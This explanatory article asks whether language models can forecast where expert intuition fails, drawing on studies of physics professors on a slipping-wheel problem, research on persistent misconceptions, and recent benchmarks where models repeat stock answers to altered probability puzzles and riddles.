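# Can language models identify where expert intuition predictably fails?

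## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Expert intuition is the fast judgement that a trained person makes by recognising a familiar kind of problem, without working it through. It is usually good, but on some problems most experts in a field expect the same wrong answer, even though the right one follows from principles they all accept. The physicist John Bell's essay *How to teach special relativity* (2004, first published in 1976) contains an example. Two spaceships with a fragile thread stretched between them start from rest and accelerate in exactly the same way, so that someone who stays behind always measures the same distance between the ships. The thread eventually breaks. When Bell put the problem to colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by his account a clear consensus formed that it would not. His survey was informal, so it shows that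 the error was common among good physicists, but not how common.

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now solve many hard problems in physics and mathematics. If they could also identify the problems experts are likely to get wrong, researchers could focus their checking where their own judgement is weakest. Whether models can do this depends on what expert intuition is, why it fails predictably, and what counts as identifying a failure.

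### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist, defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement and Klein its successes, such as those of fire commanders who usually considered a single plan and found that it worked. Research on chess fits the same account. By one estimate, a master recognises between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on the board, which is why a strong move comes to mind before any calculation.

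Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relations between the cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relations through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first, because any public clue to a stock's future would already be in its price. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his predictions came true.

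Few environments are more regular than physics, and a review cited by Kahneman and Klein lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise. So when physicists' intuition fails, the first condition, a regular environment, is probably not the problem. More likely, they have practised a great deal, but not on that kind of problem. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is normal in a profession. They also argue that people have no internal signal that distinguishes correct intuitions from faulty ones, so asking experts how sure they feel is a poor way to find the problems they are about to get wrong.

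### Why many experts make the same mistake

If intuition is recognition, experts' errors should cluster, because experts in a field have learned from much the same textbook cases. A new problem that looks like one of those cases will remind many of them of it and lead them to the same answer, even when that answer is wrong, whereas pure guessing would scatter their answers. An outsider who knows which case the experts will think of can therefore predict what most of them will answer.

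The cleanest evidence comes from chess, where psychologists have studied how a familiar solution blocks a better one (the Einstellung effect). In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) showed 17 expert and 17 novice players positions that resembled a well-known checkmate, but the defending pieces were placed so that the mate did not work. In one position, the familiar move was still decent, though not the best. Eight experts and eight novices chose it, and they kept looking at the part of the board around it until the end. An earlier study by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, which Sheridan and Reingold summarise, found that a familiar solution reduced strong players' performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker who saw a position without it.

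The familiar move was a blunder in Sheridan and Reingold's other three positions, and no expert played it. So experts drop the familiar answer when a quick look shows that it is wrong. Predictable failures should be most common where the familiar answer is plausible and nothing obvious contradicts it. One position and 17 experts are too few to show how strong the effect is in general, and choosing a second-best chess move is a milder error than expecting a false result in physics.

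### Constraint arguments

The most interesting mistakes are those someone can demonstrate without a long calculation or a new experiment. A constraint argument does this by deriving the answer from something that must hold, such as a conservation law, a symmetry, or a mathematical identity, rather than from the details of the process.

Such arguments most often come from conservation laws. Under a conservation law, the total amount of some quantity in an isolated system stays the same whatever happens inside the system. Energy, momentum and electric charge, for example, can pass from one part of the system to another, but their totals don't change. Richard Feynman stresses in *Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of his physics lectures, that the law for energy has no known exception.

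Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, derives Archimedes' principle with and without such a law. The principle is that the upward force of a fluid on a submerged body equals the weight of the fluid the body displaces. The "bottom-up" derivation follows the mechanism. Pressure in a still fluid increases by ρg per unit of depth, where ρ is the fluid's density and g is the strength of gravity. The fluid therefore pushes harder on the bottom of a submerged cylinder than on its top. For a cylinder of height h and end area A, the difference is Aρgh. Since Ah is the cylinder's volume, this is the weight of the displaced fluid.

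The "top-down" derivation uses energy conservation, without reference to pressure or molecules. A force F, just large enough to raise the body, lifts it very slowly through a height d and does work Fd. The body, whose weight is W, gains potential energy Wd, while an equal volume of fluid, whose weight is w, sinks by d to fill the gap and loses wd. Energy is conserved, so Fd = Wd − wd, and F = W − w. Without the fluid, lifting the body would take a force W, so the fluid must be supplying an upward force of w.

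Lange asks whether the second derivation explains the principle. He argues that it does only if energy conservation limits what kinds of interaction are possible, rather than just happening to hold for the kinds that exist. Someone who only wants to check an answer does not need to settle this, because the derivation gives the size of the force either way. But the derivation does not show how the fluid pushes, which may be why an expert who is picturing the process can overlook an argument of this sort.

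Physicists do not always overlook it. *Intuitive or rational?* (Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler, 2021) points out that they often use conservation laws intuitively to rule outcomes out. *When physical intuition fails* (Singh, 2016) describes asking five physics professors whether the final speed of a bullet and the block it buries itself in depends on how long the bullet takes to stop inside the block. All five said no, without hesitation. If the bullet has mass m and speed v, and the block has mass M and starts at rest, conservation of momentum gives mv = (m + M)V for their final speed V, which does not depend on the stopping time.

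### Solving, error forecasting and finding

A problem is counterintuitive when its correct answer differs from the one that some stated group of people expects. A model can show three different abilities with such problems:

- Solving is giving the correct answer to a counterintuitive problem that someone else has posed.
- Error forecasting is saying in advance which problems people will get wrong, and which wrong answer they will give.
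- Finding is producing a new case in which experts are wrong and a demonstration of the correct answer is available.

The bullet problem shows how little solving a problem has to do with predicting that experts will get it wrong, or with finding such a problem. Singh also gave twenty professors, including the same five, a close analogue about a spinning wheel that drops onto a floor, and none had an intuition that led to the right answer. A model with a good command of mechanics would solve both problems by similar reasoning, but its solutions would not show that professors answer the first instantly and get the second wrong. That difference depends on what professors have practised, and someone could know all of mechanics without knowing it. Finding such a problem is harder still. Someone who had only the bullet problem would need to think of replacing straight-line motion with rotation,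 suspect that the change would mislead professors while leaving the physics nearly the same, and then prove the answer.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) gives some direct evidence of the gap between solving problems and forecasting errors. Models that were good at solving problems were poor judges of which ones students find difficult. Larger models were not reliably better, and tended to agree with one another rather than with the students. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' inability to suppress what they know when playing a weaker student. The study used only prompts without worked examples, so giving models real records of student errors might improve the forecasts.

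A correct forecast does not guarantee a correct solution either. A model may repeat from its training data that most people get a famous puzzle wrong, yet fail to solve a new problem of the same kind. To check whether a model is only repeating its training data, researchers can vary the problem and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

### Whose intuition

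Many studies of mistaken intuition don't test experts. The best-known puzzle from these studies is probably the bat and ball. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein report that about 50% of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, rising to 90% at somewhat less selective ones. The puzzle requires no professional training, so it measures lay intuition.

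Student intuition is different again, because students have learned part of a subject. Kryjevskaia and her co-authors describe a question about two identical boxes that stay at rest on surfaces of different roughness while each is pulled horizontally with the same force. Many students answer that friction is greater on the rougher surface, sometimes minutes after reasoning correctly about a single box. Since neither box moves, friction must equal the pull in both cases. Some students defend the wrong answer with a textbook formula that does not apply here. The researchers argue that an expert sees at once that the forces balance and ignores the roughness.

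In physics teaching, a misconception is a stable wrong idea that produces the same wrong answers across many problems. A model trained on the literature about student misconceptions might predict the errors of a first-year class very well and still be wrong about the professor, who no longer makes most of them.

Experts do have failures of their own. In a 1971 study that Kahneman and Klein recount, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked statisticians and specialists in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic experiments. They chose badly when they followed their intuition, although they knew the relevant rules. But research comparing experts with novices has seldom looked for such cases, and Singh notes that it has typically used problems that professors find easy.

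### What a full test needs

A test of whether a model can identify failures of expert intuition needs four things:

1. A verified answer to every problem, resting on a proof, a computation or an experiment and not on expert opinion.
2. Answers from a named group of experts, who give them before they see the solution.
3. The model's forecast of those answers, which it makes without access to them and which includes the particular wrong answer it expects.
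4. Ordinary control problems, on which the experts are right, mixed in without any label.

The experts' answers depend a good deal on the time allowed. Bell remarked that many people who first got the thread wrong got it right on further reflection, and Singh thought her professors, who each discussed the wheel for 15 to 30 minutes, would have solved it with more time. A test of intuition should therefore record the first answer separately from any later one.

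The forecast is more useful with a probability attached, because we can then measure the model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives an 80% chance of expert error on each of fifty problems, the experts should be wrong on about forty of them.

Without controls, a model could score perfectly by always saying that the experts are wrong. On a test with ten counterintuitive problems and ten ordinary ones, the same model would get half right, which is no better than chance. It would do worse still in daily research, where experts are usually right. Controls also matter when a test asks models to solve the problems themselves. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), a test of models on the effects of public policies, sorts its cases into obvious, ambiguous and counterintuitive ones. On the harder of its two question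 formats, the models together got 69% of the counterintuitive cases right and 68.2% of the obvious ones, so the score on the counterintuitive cases is not evidence of a misleading intuition.

Testing whether a model can find such failures requires a different order of steps, because the model supplies the problem itself. It would first have to write down the problem, the correct answer with its proof, and the wrong answer it expects from a named group of experts. The experts would then see the question and answer it before seeing the proof.

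## Physicists on a problem that a conservation law settles

Singh's interviews about the spinning wheel supply two of the four things a full test needs. The correct answer has a proof, and twenty physics professors gave their own answers before seeing the proof. Nobody forecast those answers, and the only control was the bullet question, which Singh put to five of the twenty. The study is still worth examining closely because Singh recorded the professors' reasoning as well as their conclusions.

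### What the professors answered

A rigid wheel spinning about a frictionless axis drops onto a level floor, slips for a while, and then rolls without slipping. Air resistance is negligible. Singh asked how the wheel's forward speed, once it is rolling, depends on the coefficient of friction μ between wheel and floor. μ is the friction force divided by the force pressing the two surfaces together, so it is low for ice and high for a rough surface. The correct answer is that the final speed does not depend on μ.

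Singh adapted the question from an exercise in a standard first-year textbook, and solving it takes no advanced physics. She asked each professor first for an intuition and the reasons behind it, and took notes instead of taping the conversation. Seven professors went to the chalkboard and drew the wheel. Only three tried to calculate. None settled on the right answer, and their reasoning fell into five groups:

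| Professors | Reasoning | Effect they expected from more friction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A stronger friction force wastes more energy | Lower final speed |
| 5 | The wheel stops slipping sooner, so it wastes less energy | Higher final speed |
| 3 | Without friction the wheel would never roll at all | Higher final speed |
| 3 | The force and the slipping time pull in opposite directions | Lower (two professors), unsure (one) |
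| 4 | No clear opinion | None stated |

Eight professors therefore expected a rougher floor to make the wheel faster, seven expected it to make the wheel slower, and five did not commit to either. Someone who knew professors well might have forecast that they would expect friction to matter, but could have done little better than chance at forecasting which effect they would expect. Singh writes that seventeen of the twenty focused almost exclusively on either the friction force or the slipping time. That count includes the four who gave no clear opinion, so the table firmly supports the description for thirteen.

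Most of Singh's professors also admitted that they had little intuition about the wheel problem. Some had a wrong intuition, and others had none and improvised. Bell's colleagues, by contrast, reached a clear consensus on the wrong answer to the thread problem. Three of Singh's professors said they had seen a problem of this type before, but one of them could not remember the answer.

Singh also gave the question to 67 students as a quiz, shortly after an exam on rotation and rolling. The largest group, 25 students (37%), wrote that friction opposes the wheel's motion and slows it down. They overlooked that the wheel has no forward speed when it lands, so friction is the force that gets it moving. Another 18 (27%) saw this and concluded that more friction gives more speed, and six (9%) based their answer on how long the wheel slips. Seven students (10.5%) gave the right answer, but only one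 of them with sound reasoning.

A grader who looked only at final answers would have wrongly ranked the students above the professors. The professors nearly always considered the spin and the forward motion together, and many checked extreme cases or looked for a conservation law. The students seldom did any of this. Singh's follow-up, *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* (2016), adds that no student tried a calculation. When she asked what would make the wheel move forward, some students thought the impact itself would.

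The wording may have pushed the students toward a wrong answer. Their version ended with a question about whether the speed would be larger or smaller on ice than on a rough surface, which suggests that the speeds must differ. The professors' version did not include that question, although "how does it depend" hints at the same thing more mildly. That milder hint can't explain much, because Singh phrased the bullet question the same way and all five professors who heard it rejected the suggestion.

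### Two ways to derive the answer

The short derivation uses angular momentum, which measures how much rotational motion a body has about a chosen point. Only a torque about that point can change it. A force's torque is its strength multiplied by the distance from the point to the line along which the force acts, so a force whose line runs through the point exerts no torque about it.

Friction acts along the floor, so its line of action passes through the point where the wheel lands, and its torque about that point is zero. The wheel's weight and the upward push of the floor are equal and opposite and act along the same vertical line, so their torques cancel. The wheel's angular momentum about the landing point therefore stays constant while the wheel slips.

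Let the wheel have mass m, radius r and initial angular speed ω₀, and let I be its moment of inertia, which depends on how its mass is spread around the axle. When it lands, its angular momentum about the chosen point comes only from its spin and equals Iω₀. When it rolls with forward speed v and angular speed ω, the forward motion contributes as well, and the total is Iω + mrv. Rolling without slipping means that v = rω. So

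Iω₀ = (I + mr²)ω, and v = rω₀ / (1 + mr²/I).

The answer doesn't depend on the coefficient of friction. It is the same even when the coefficient varies, as on a floor with patches of ice and sandpaper, provided that the wheel ends up rolling.

The longer derivation follows the forces. Friction pushes the wheel forward with a force μmg, where g is the strength of gravity, so the wheel accelerates at μg and has forward speed μgt after a time t. The same force slows the spin. The speed of the rim relative to the axle starts at rω₀ and falls to rω₀ − μmgr²t/I. Slipping ends when the two speeds are equal, which happens at

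t = rω₀ / [μg(1 + mr²/I)].

The final speed is this time multiplied by the acceleration μg. It doesn't depend on μ, because the force is proportional to μ and the time it acts is inversely proportional to μ.

For a solid disc, I = ½mr², so the final speed is one third of rω₀. Take a disc of radius 0.3 m that spins at 30 radians per second, a little under five turns a second. Its rim moves at 9 m/s, and it should end up rolling at 3 m/s. Two floors, one with four times the friction of the other, give these figures:

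| μ | Acceleration | Slipping time | Distance covered while slipping | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.96 m/s² | 1.53 s | 2.29 m | 3 m/s |
| 0.8 | 7.85 m/s² | 0.38 s | 0.57 m | 3 m/s |

One professor made a mistake about the distances after a very good start. He compared the wheel to a pool ball that slips before it rolls, drew the speeds and the friction force, and wrote down the correct equations. Then, without solving them, he inferred that the wheel covers the same distance before rolling whatever the friction. The distance is actually four times as long on the smoother floor, though the wheel's speed when it starts rolling is the same on both floors.

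His comparison was sound, though. A ball that lands with forward speed v₀ and no spin slows until it rolls, and the same argument about the landing point gives a final speed of v₀ / (1 + I/mr²). For a solid ball, this is five sevenths of v₀. If air resistance is negligible, a bowling ball that starts at 7 m/s without spin will end up rolling at 5 m/s on any lane.

### Why good methods led the professors astray

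The disc loses two thirds of its initial energy on either floor, because the rough floor rubs four times as hard but the rim slides only a quarter as far before the disc rolls. Ten professors argued from wasted energy and wrongly assumed that the amount depends on the friction. Five noticed only the stronger friction and concluded that the rough floor wastes more energy, and the other five noticed only the shorter slide and concluded that it wastes less.

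Three others checked an extreme case, a method that physicists rightly teach. On a frictionless floor the wheel would spin in place forever, so they concluded that more friction must mean more speed. But the wheel reaches 3 m/s for every value of μ above zero. The time this takes grows without limit as μ shrinks, and is about five minutes when μ is 0.001. With no friction, the wheel never starts to roll, so it has no final rolling speed. Mathematicians call this a singular limit, because what holds at the limit differs from what holds arbitrarily close to it.

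These professors would have been right if the question had been about the discs' speeds at a given moment soon after landing. At 0.38 seconds, the disc on the rough floor is moving at 3 m/s and the disc on the smoother one at only 0.75 m/s. Everyday experience consists mostly of such comparisons. One professor told Singh that he found the result very counterintuitive because it gives a wheel on ice the same final speed as a wheel on a rough surface. His unease is reasonable for real ice, since five minutes of air resistance would change the result. Singh makes the same point about idealised problems generally.

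Most instructively, more than half of the professors suggested using a conservation principle, usually angular momentum, but none could work out how to apply it. One was reminded of aircraft wheels at landing and spent several minutes imitating a touchdown with his hands. His first idea was to use angular momentum, but he dropped it because the floor exerts a torque on the wheel.

His objection holds if the reference point is the disc's centre. Friction acts at a distance r from the centre, so it exerts a torque of μmgr about that point, and the disc's angular momentum about its centre falls by two thirds. The same force has no torque about the landing point. He had the right principle but gave it up because he calculated the torque about the wrong point. Physicists usually pick the centre of a spinning body without thinking about it, which probably explains why no one used the point on the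 floor instead.

In the bullet problem, too, two effects cancel, because a softer block stops the bullet with a weaker force that acts for longer. Singh attributes the professors' immediate success on that problem to familiarity. This is plausible, but the bullet problem is also easier in another way. It can be solved with conservation of ordinary momentum, which doesn't require choosing a reference point, and several of the professors failed at that step in the wheel problem. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the extra step.

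### Wheels, pendulums and falling bombs

Trained people had misjudged wheels before Singh's professors did. In *Understanding wheel dynamics*, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990) ran five experiments in which undergraduates made highly erroneous judgements, both when they solved written problems and when they watched wheels in motion. Bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers who were then given the problems showed similar misunderstandings.

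The path of a reflector on a rolling bicycle wheel never loops back on itself. An article in ACCESS Magazine reports that physics teachers and experienced cyclists think it does, which is one of the errors that Proffitt and his colleagues found. Relative to the axle, the rim moves at the bicycle's speed, and the reflector, which is closer to the axle, moves more slowly. So even at the bottom of the wheel, where the reflector moves backward relative to the axle, it still moves forward along the road. If the bicycle travels at 5 m/s and the reflector sits five sevenths of the way from axle to rim, its forward speed never falls below about 1.4 m/s.

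Proffitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of properties that matter. A person can treat a falling stone as a single moving point, but a wheel's motion also depends on how its mass is distributed, and people do not spontaneously combine the two. In Singh's problem, the solid disc ends with a forward speed of a third of rω₀, or 3 m/s. A hoop with the same radius and initial spin, but all its mass at the rim, would end with half of rω₀, or 4.5 m/s. Friction does not affect the final speed, but the professors spent their time on it because Singh had asked about it.

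An earlier paper, *Understanding natural dynamics* (Proffitt and Gilden, 1989), makes the stronger claim that people judging motion can effectively use only one salient dimension of information. Thirteen of the professors fit that description. But the same professors had no trouble tracking how friction affects both spin and forward motion, and Singh notes that they quickly solve familiar problems that require two conservation laws at once. So for experts, the limit seems to apply to combinations they have not practised.

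Even physics professors can make mistakes about acceleration. Frederick Reif, a physicist who studied how people learn physics, and his colleague Sue Allen tested people's understanding of it at the University of California, Berkeley, and published the work in 1992. In an account quoted in Hake's *Understanding Motion* (2008), Reif says that he and his co-workers described 15 situations and asked people whether the acceleration at certain points was zero and, if not, which way it pointed. Students who had worked with the concept for at least two months got at most 35% right. The professors, who had all recently taught the introductory course, did much better, but one answered only 10 of the 15 correctly.

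One of the situations was a swinging pendulum. Reif reported in Physics Today (1986) that many students think the acceleration is zero where the bob stops at the end of its swing, or at the lowest point, where it moves fastest. The acceleration is never zero. At the end of the swing the speed is zero but about to change, and at the bottom the direction of motion is changing. The acceleration at the bottom is easy to underestimate. For a bob released from 60 degrees, energy conservation gives a value of g, directed upward toward the pivot. An expert who associates acceleration with a change in speed will miss it. Reif's account shows that professors make such mistakes, but a single low score is not enough to estimate how common they are.

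Physicists do very well on the best-known misconceptions. In *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, Donley and Ashcraft (1992) asked people to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a bomb dropped from an aircraft in level flight. The bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed, so it falls along a curve, but many people draw a line straight down. All seven physics professors drew a correct path, compared with two of eight psychology professors, nine of thirteen professors from other departments, and 43% of students in the third term of the more advanced physics sequence. The physicists made only one error across all the problems, probably because of a misunderstanding of the instructions. They also predicted most of the students' errors.

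The sample was only seven professors, but their near-perfect score on problems that most students get wrong suggests that students' mistakes are a poor guide to professors' mistakes. The bomb problem is a standard classroom case that these professors had dealt with many times, whereas most of the professors in Singh's study had rarely thought about the slipping phase of a wheel.

### Misconceptions that training does not erase

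The physicists who drew the bomb's path had as much time as they wanted. Experiments that demand a quick answer are less reassuring. In one, published in 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel had 150 undergraduates judge 200 scientific statements true or false as quickly as possible, according to Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction*. Some statements agreed with everyday intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth". Others covered the same idea but contradicted intuition, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". If learning science replaced the earlier idea, both kinds of statement should be equally easy to judge.

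In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) summarise an earlier finding that, for 86% of the 50 concepts tested, people responded more slowly or less accurately to statements that clashed with intuition. Their own experiment compared 104 students with 48 older adults, ten of whom were science professors. The older adults were as accurate as the students, but the clashing statements slowed them down more, and even the professors were slowed. They conclude that intuition "can be overridden but not overwritten".

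Ten professors from departments as different as geology, psychology and physics cannot show much about any one field, since each judged mostly material from outside their own. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) tests expert intuition more directly. In it, 25 people with doctorates in physics, 17 of them university professors, judged matched pairs of simple statements, with at most ten seconds for each statement. They judged 96.3% of the physics statements correctly when the everyday idea led to the right answer, but only 80.6% when it led to the wrong one. Their average response time rose from 3.5 to 4.2 seconds.

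Physicists misjudged nearly one in five elementary physics statements that played on a common misconception. Their accuracy was lower on these than on other physics statements, by about as much as in biology, where they scored 76.4% on misleading statements and 89.6% on the others. Taken at face value, these results mean that a doctorate in physics made people better at judging physics statements overall but did little to protect them from the misleading ones. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues advise caution in comparing the subjects, partly because they did not match the physics and biology statements for length.

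People can also do worse on short true-or-false statements because they know too much. Shtulman and Harrington list "Heat increases an object's weight" as a sample statement and score it as false. By relativity, an object does weigh more when hot, though by far too little to measure on any ordinary scale. A physicist who hesitated over that statement, or called it true, would be showing expertise rather than a childhood intuition. Such causes could explain some of the measured errors and delays, but probably not all of them.

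Brain imaging adds some support for the idea that misconceptions persist in experts. Steve Masson and his colleagues showed diagrams of simple electric circuits to physics undergraduates and humanities students. Some diagrams matched the common belief that a single wire from a battery can light a bulb. According to *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research*, when the physics students judged these circuits, they showed more activity in frontal regions associated with inhibition, which means holding back a ready response. Masson and his colleagues concluded that the students still had the misconception and were suppressing it. The physicists with doctorates showed a broadly similar pattern when statements clashed with everyday ideas.

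That conclusion depends on inferring a mental process from an active brain region, and the same region can be active for several reasons. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge this and call for considerable caution about their own scans. The standard for "expert" was also modest in the circuit study, where the trained group had taken at least five college physics courses. The errors and response times are the stronger evidence, because interpreting them doesn't require a theory of what a frontal region does.

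These slips differ from the failure on the wheel problem. A physicist who misjudges a statement about heat in four seconds would probably correct the answer if given a minute, while Singh's professors were still stuck after 15 minutes. The slips also follow known misconceptions, which test writers use as wrong options in concept inventories (multiple-choice tests for students), so someone with a list of those misconceptions could predict many of the slips. The list would have helped little with the wheel problem, because the most common student error, thinking that friction can only slow the wheel down, was rare among the professors.

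### Where similar problems might lie

Singh's result is strong for the problem she used. If the twenty professors were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all professors would give the right answer under the same conditions. But she does not describe them as a random sample. Several professors also disliked having to think on the spot, and Singh expected them to succeed with more time. The grouping of their answers also depends on one researcher's notes.

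The choice of problem limits the study more than the number of professors does. Singh picked the wheel problem because physicists lack intuition about it, and she remarks that this is true of few introductory problems. Interviewing more professors about the wheel would not show how many such problems exist. The study does offer a set of mechanisms, each of which suggests a feature to look for in other problems.

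Compensating effects occur when one change affects the result in two ways that cancel. For example, gravity pulls harder on a heavier body, but that body is harder to accelerate by the same factor, so without air heavy and light bodies fall together. Physicists learn this early and are no longer fooled by it, but a less familiar problem with the same structure might fool them, especially if the wording draws attention to one of the two effects. In the two-box problem, surface roughness distracts many students in this way, and Kryjevskaia and colleagues expect an expert to ignore it. None of Singh's professors concluded that friction was irrelevant in the wheel problem.

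Singular limits mislead only people who check extreme cases, which is usually a good habit. A swinging pendulum with no friction never comes to rest, while one with the slightest friction eventually does, so the frictionless case is a bad guide to where a real pendulum ends up. The same mistake can occur with any question about the final state of a process that takes longer and longer as some quantity approaches zero, because an expert who sets that quantity to zero is checking a process that never finishes.

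The wrong choice of system is harder to spot, because the expert's reasoning may contain no false statement. A conservation law seems to fail because something outside the system exerts a force or a torque, and including another body or measuring from another point removes the difficulty. People may make a related mistake about the reflector on the bicycle wheel. Seen from the axle, it moves backward for half of each turn, and people who picture that circle could easily assume that it also moves backward relative to the road. Experts may fail in this way on problems where an unusual choice of system reveals a conserved quantity that the usual choice hides.

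A person or a model could look for all these features by examining the physics, without asking any experts. That would produce candidates, but many of them would mislead nobody. The bullet and the block have compensating effects, like the wheel, but all five professors saw through them at once.

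## Counterintuitive problems in probability and public policy

A model that searched physics for compensating effects or singular limits would be of little use if it got the resulting problems wrong too. Solving such problems is also the easiest of the three abilities to measure, because researchers only need problems with known answers. Physics has its own problem sets, but two experiments from 2026 measured this ability in other fields, one with probability puzzles and the other with published findings about public policy.

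### Twenty probability problems

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested 16 model configurations from eight companies, half with chain of thought and half without, on 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems. Each configuration answered every question four times. Accuracy averaged 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning on, reached 0.84 on the counterintuitive problems. Chain of thought made little difference on the standard exercises but helped nearly every model on the counterintuitive ones.

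*Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (2026) contains the full set, with solutions. In one problem, a host tosses a fair coin 100 times. Alice scores a point whenever two heads come up in a row, and Bob scores one whenever a tail follows a head. Bob wins about 48.6% of the time and Alice about 45.8%, with a draw otherwise, even though both have the same expected score of just under 25 points. Alice's points come in clusters, since three heads in a row give her two. She therefore tends to win by larger margins, and because the expected scores are equal, she must win less often.

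Part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.59 probably comes from ordinary difficulty. One of the 20 problems requires four separate sums over the moments at which a game might end, and a model can get that wrong even if no intuition misleads it. Two other problems have debatable answers. In one, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and a witness sees that one of the two is a petunia. The official answer is that both are petunias with probability 1/2, which is right if the witness saw one particular plant, because 50 of the other 100 plants are petunias. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the probability is 1/3. The other debatable problem has two accepted answers.

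Each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points. A couple of doubtful problems could therefore account for much of the 16 points that the best configuration lost, but not for a gap of 37 points.

### The golden sheep

The most useful of the 20 problems is a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic game, a car stands behind one of three doors and a sheep or goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal an animal and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three, though many people think it makes no difference.

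In the variant, one of the two sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep rather than the car. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart. He opens a door that hides a sheep and that the contestant did not pick, choosing at random if there are two such doors. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

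Imagine 600 games, with each prize behind the chosen door in 200 of them:

| Behind the chosen door | Games | Games in which the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Where the golden sheep then is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 100 | Behind the other closed door |
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 | Behind the chosen door |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 | (does not arise) |

If the chosen door hides the car, both other doors hide sheep, and the host reveals the ordinary one half the time. If it hides the golden sheep, he must reveal the ordinary one, because he never opens the door with the car. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he can only reveal the golden one, and the contestant would have seen that. The contestant therefore sees the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and in 200 of these the golden sheep is behind the chosen door. Staying wins two times in three. In the notation of Bayes' theorem,

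P(golden sheep chosen | ordinary sheep shown) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

A shorter argument starts from the classic result. The host never reveals the car, so it is still behind the chosen door with probability 1/3 and behind the other closed door with probability 2/3. Once the host reveals the ordinary sheep, the golden sheep must be behind the closed door that doesn't hide the car. The golden sheep is therefore behind the chosen door with probability 2/3, so a player who wants it should stay.

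Several models answered "switch". This error is more informative than a wrong number in a long calculation, because a model would make it if it recognised the famous problem and repeated the usual answer. Chess experts did something similar when a position reminded them of a well-known checkmate. Avena and colleagues don't give a count for this question, so it isn't clear how common the error was.

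### Disguised and altered puzzles

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling the answer to a famous problem by changing the problem. They can disguise it with a new story that has the same mathematical structure, or alter it by keeping the story but changing a detail that the answer depends on.

Avena and colleagues disguised several classic paradoxes. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their accuracy dropped by over 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the source anyway, so the drop may understate how much they rely on recall. But a new story can also be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to memory. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) found that rewording unseen problems selected by a simple rule raised models' accuracy on them by 11%.

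Altered puzzles give clearer evidence, because a model that recalls the old answer gets the new question wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which requires no trick. Nine models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions.

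The models' errors seem to come from memorisation. Some models could complete many of the riddles almost word for word from the first 40% of the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, none of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, and they had to give a single answer with a one-sentence explanation, so this was close to a test of first impressions. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick in most of the altered riddles.

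Other tests from 2025 had similar results with puzzles that require more logic. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial, and every model did better on the hard originals than on the easy versions. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Models solved the originals with near-perfect accuracy, but on the variants they often repeated the stock solution and did worse than people. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) showed models the original problem, or other altered problems with their solutions. This improved accuracy on altered school problems, but it stayed more than 30% below accuracy on the originals.

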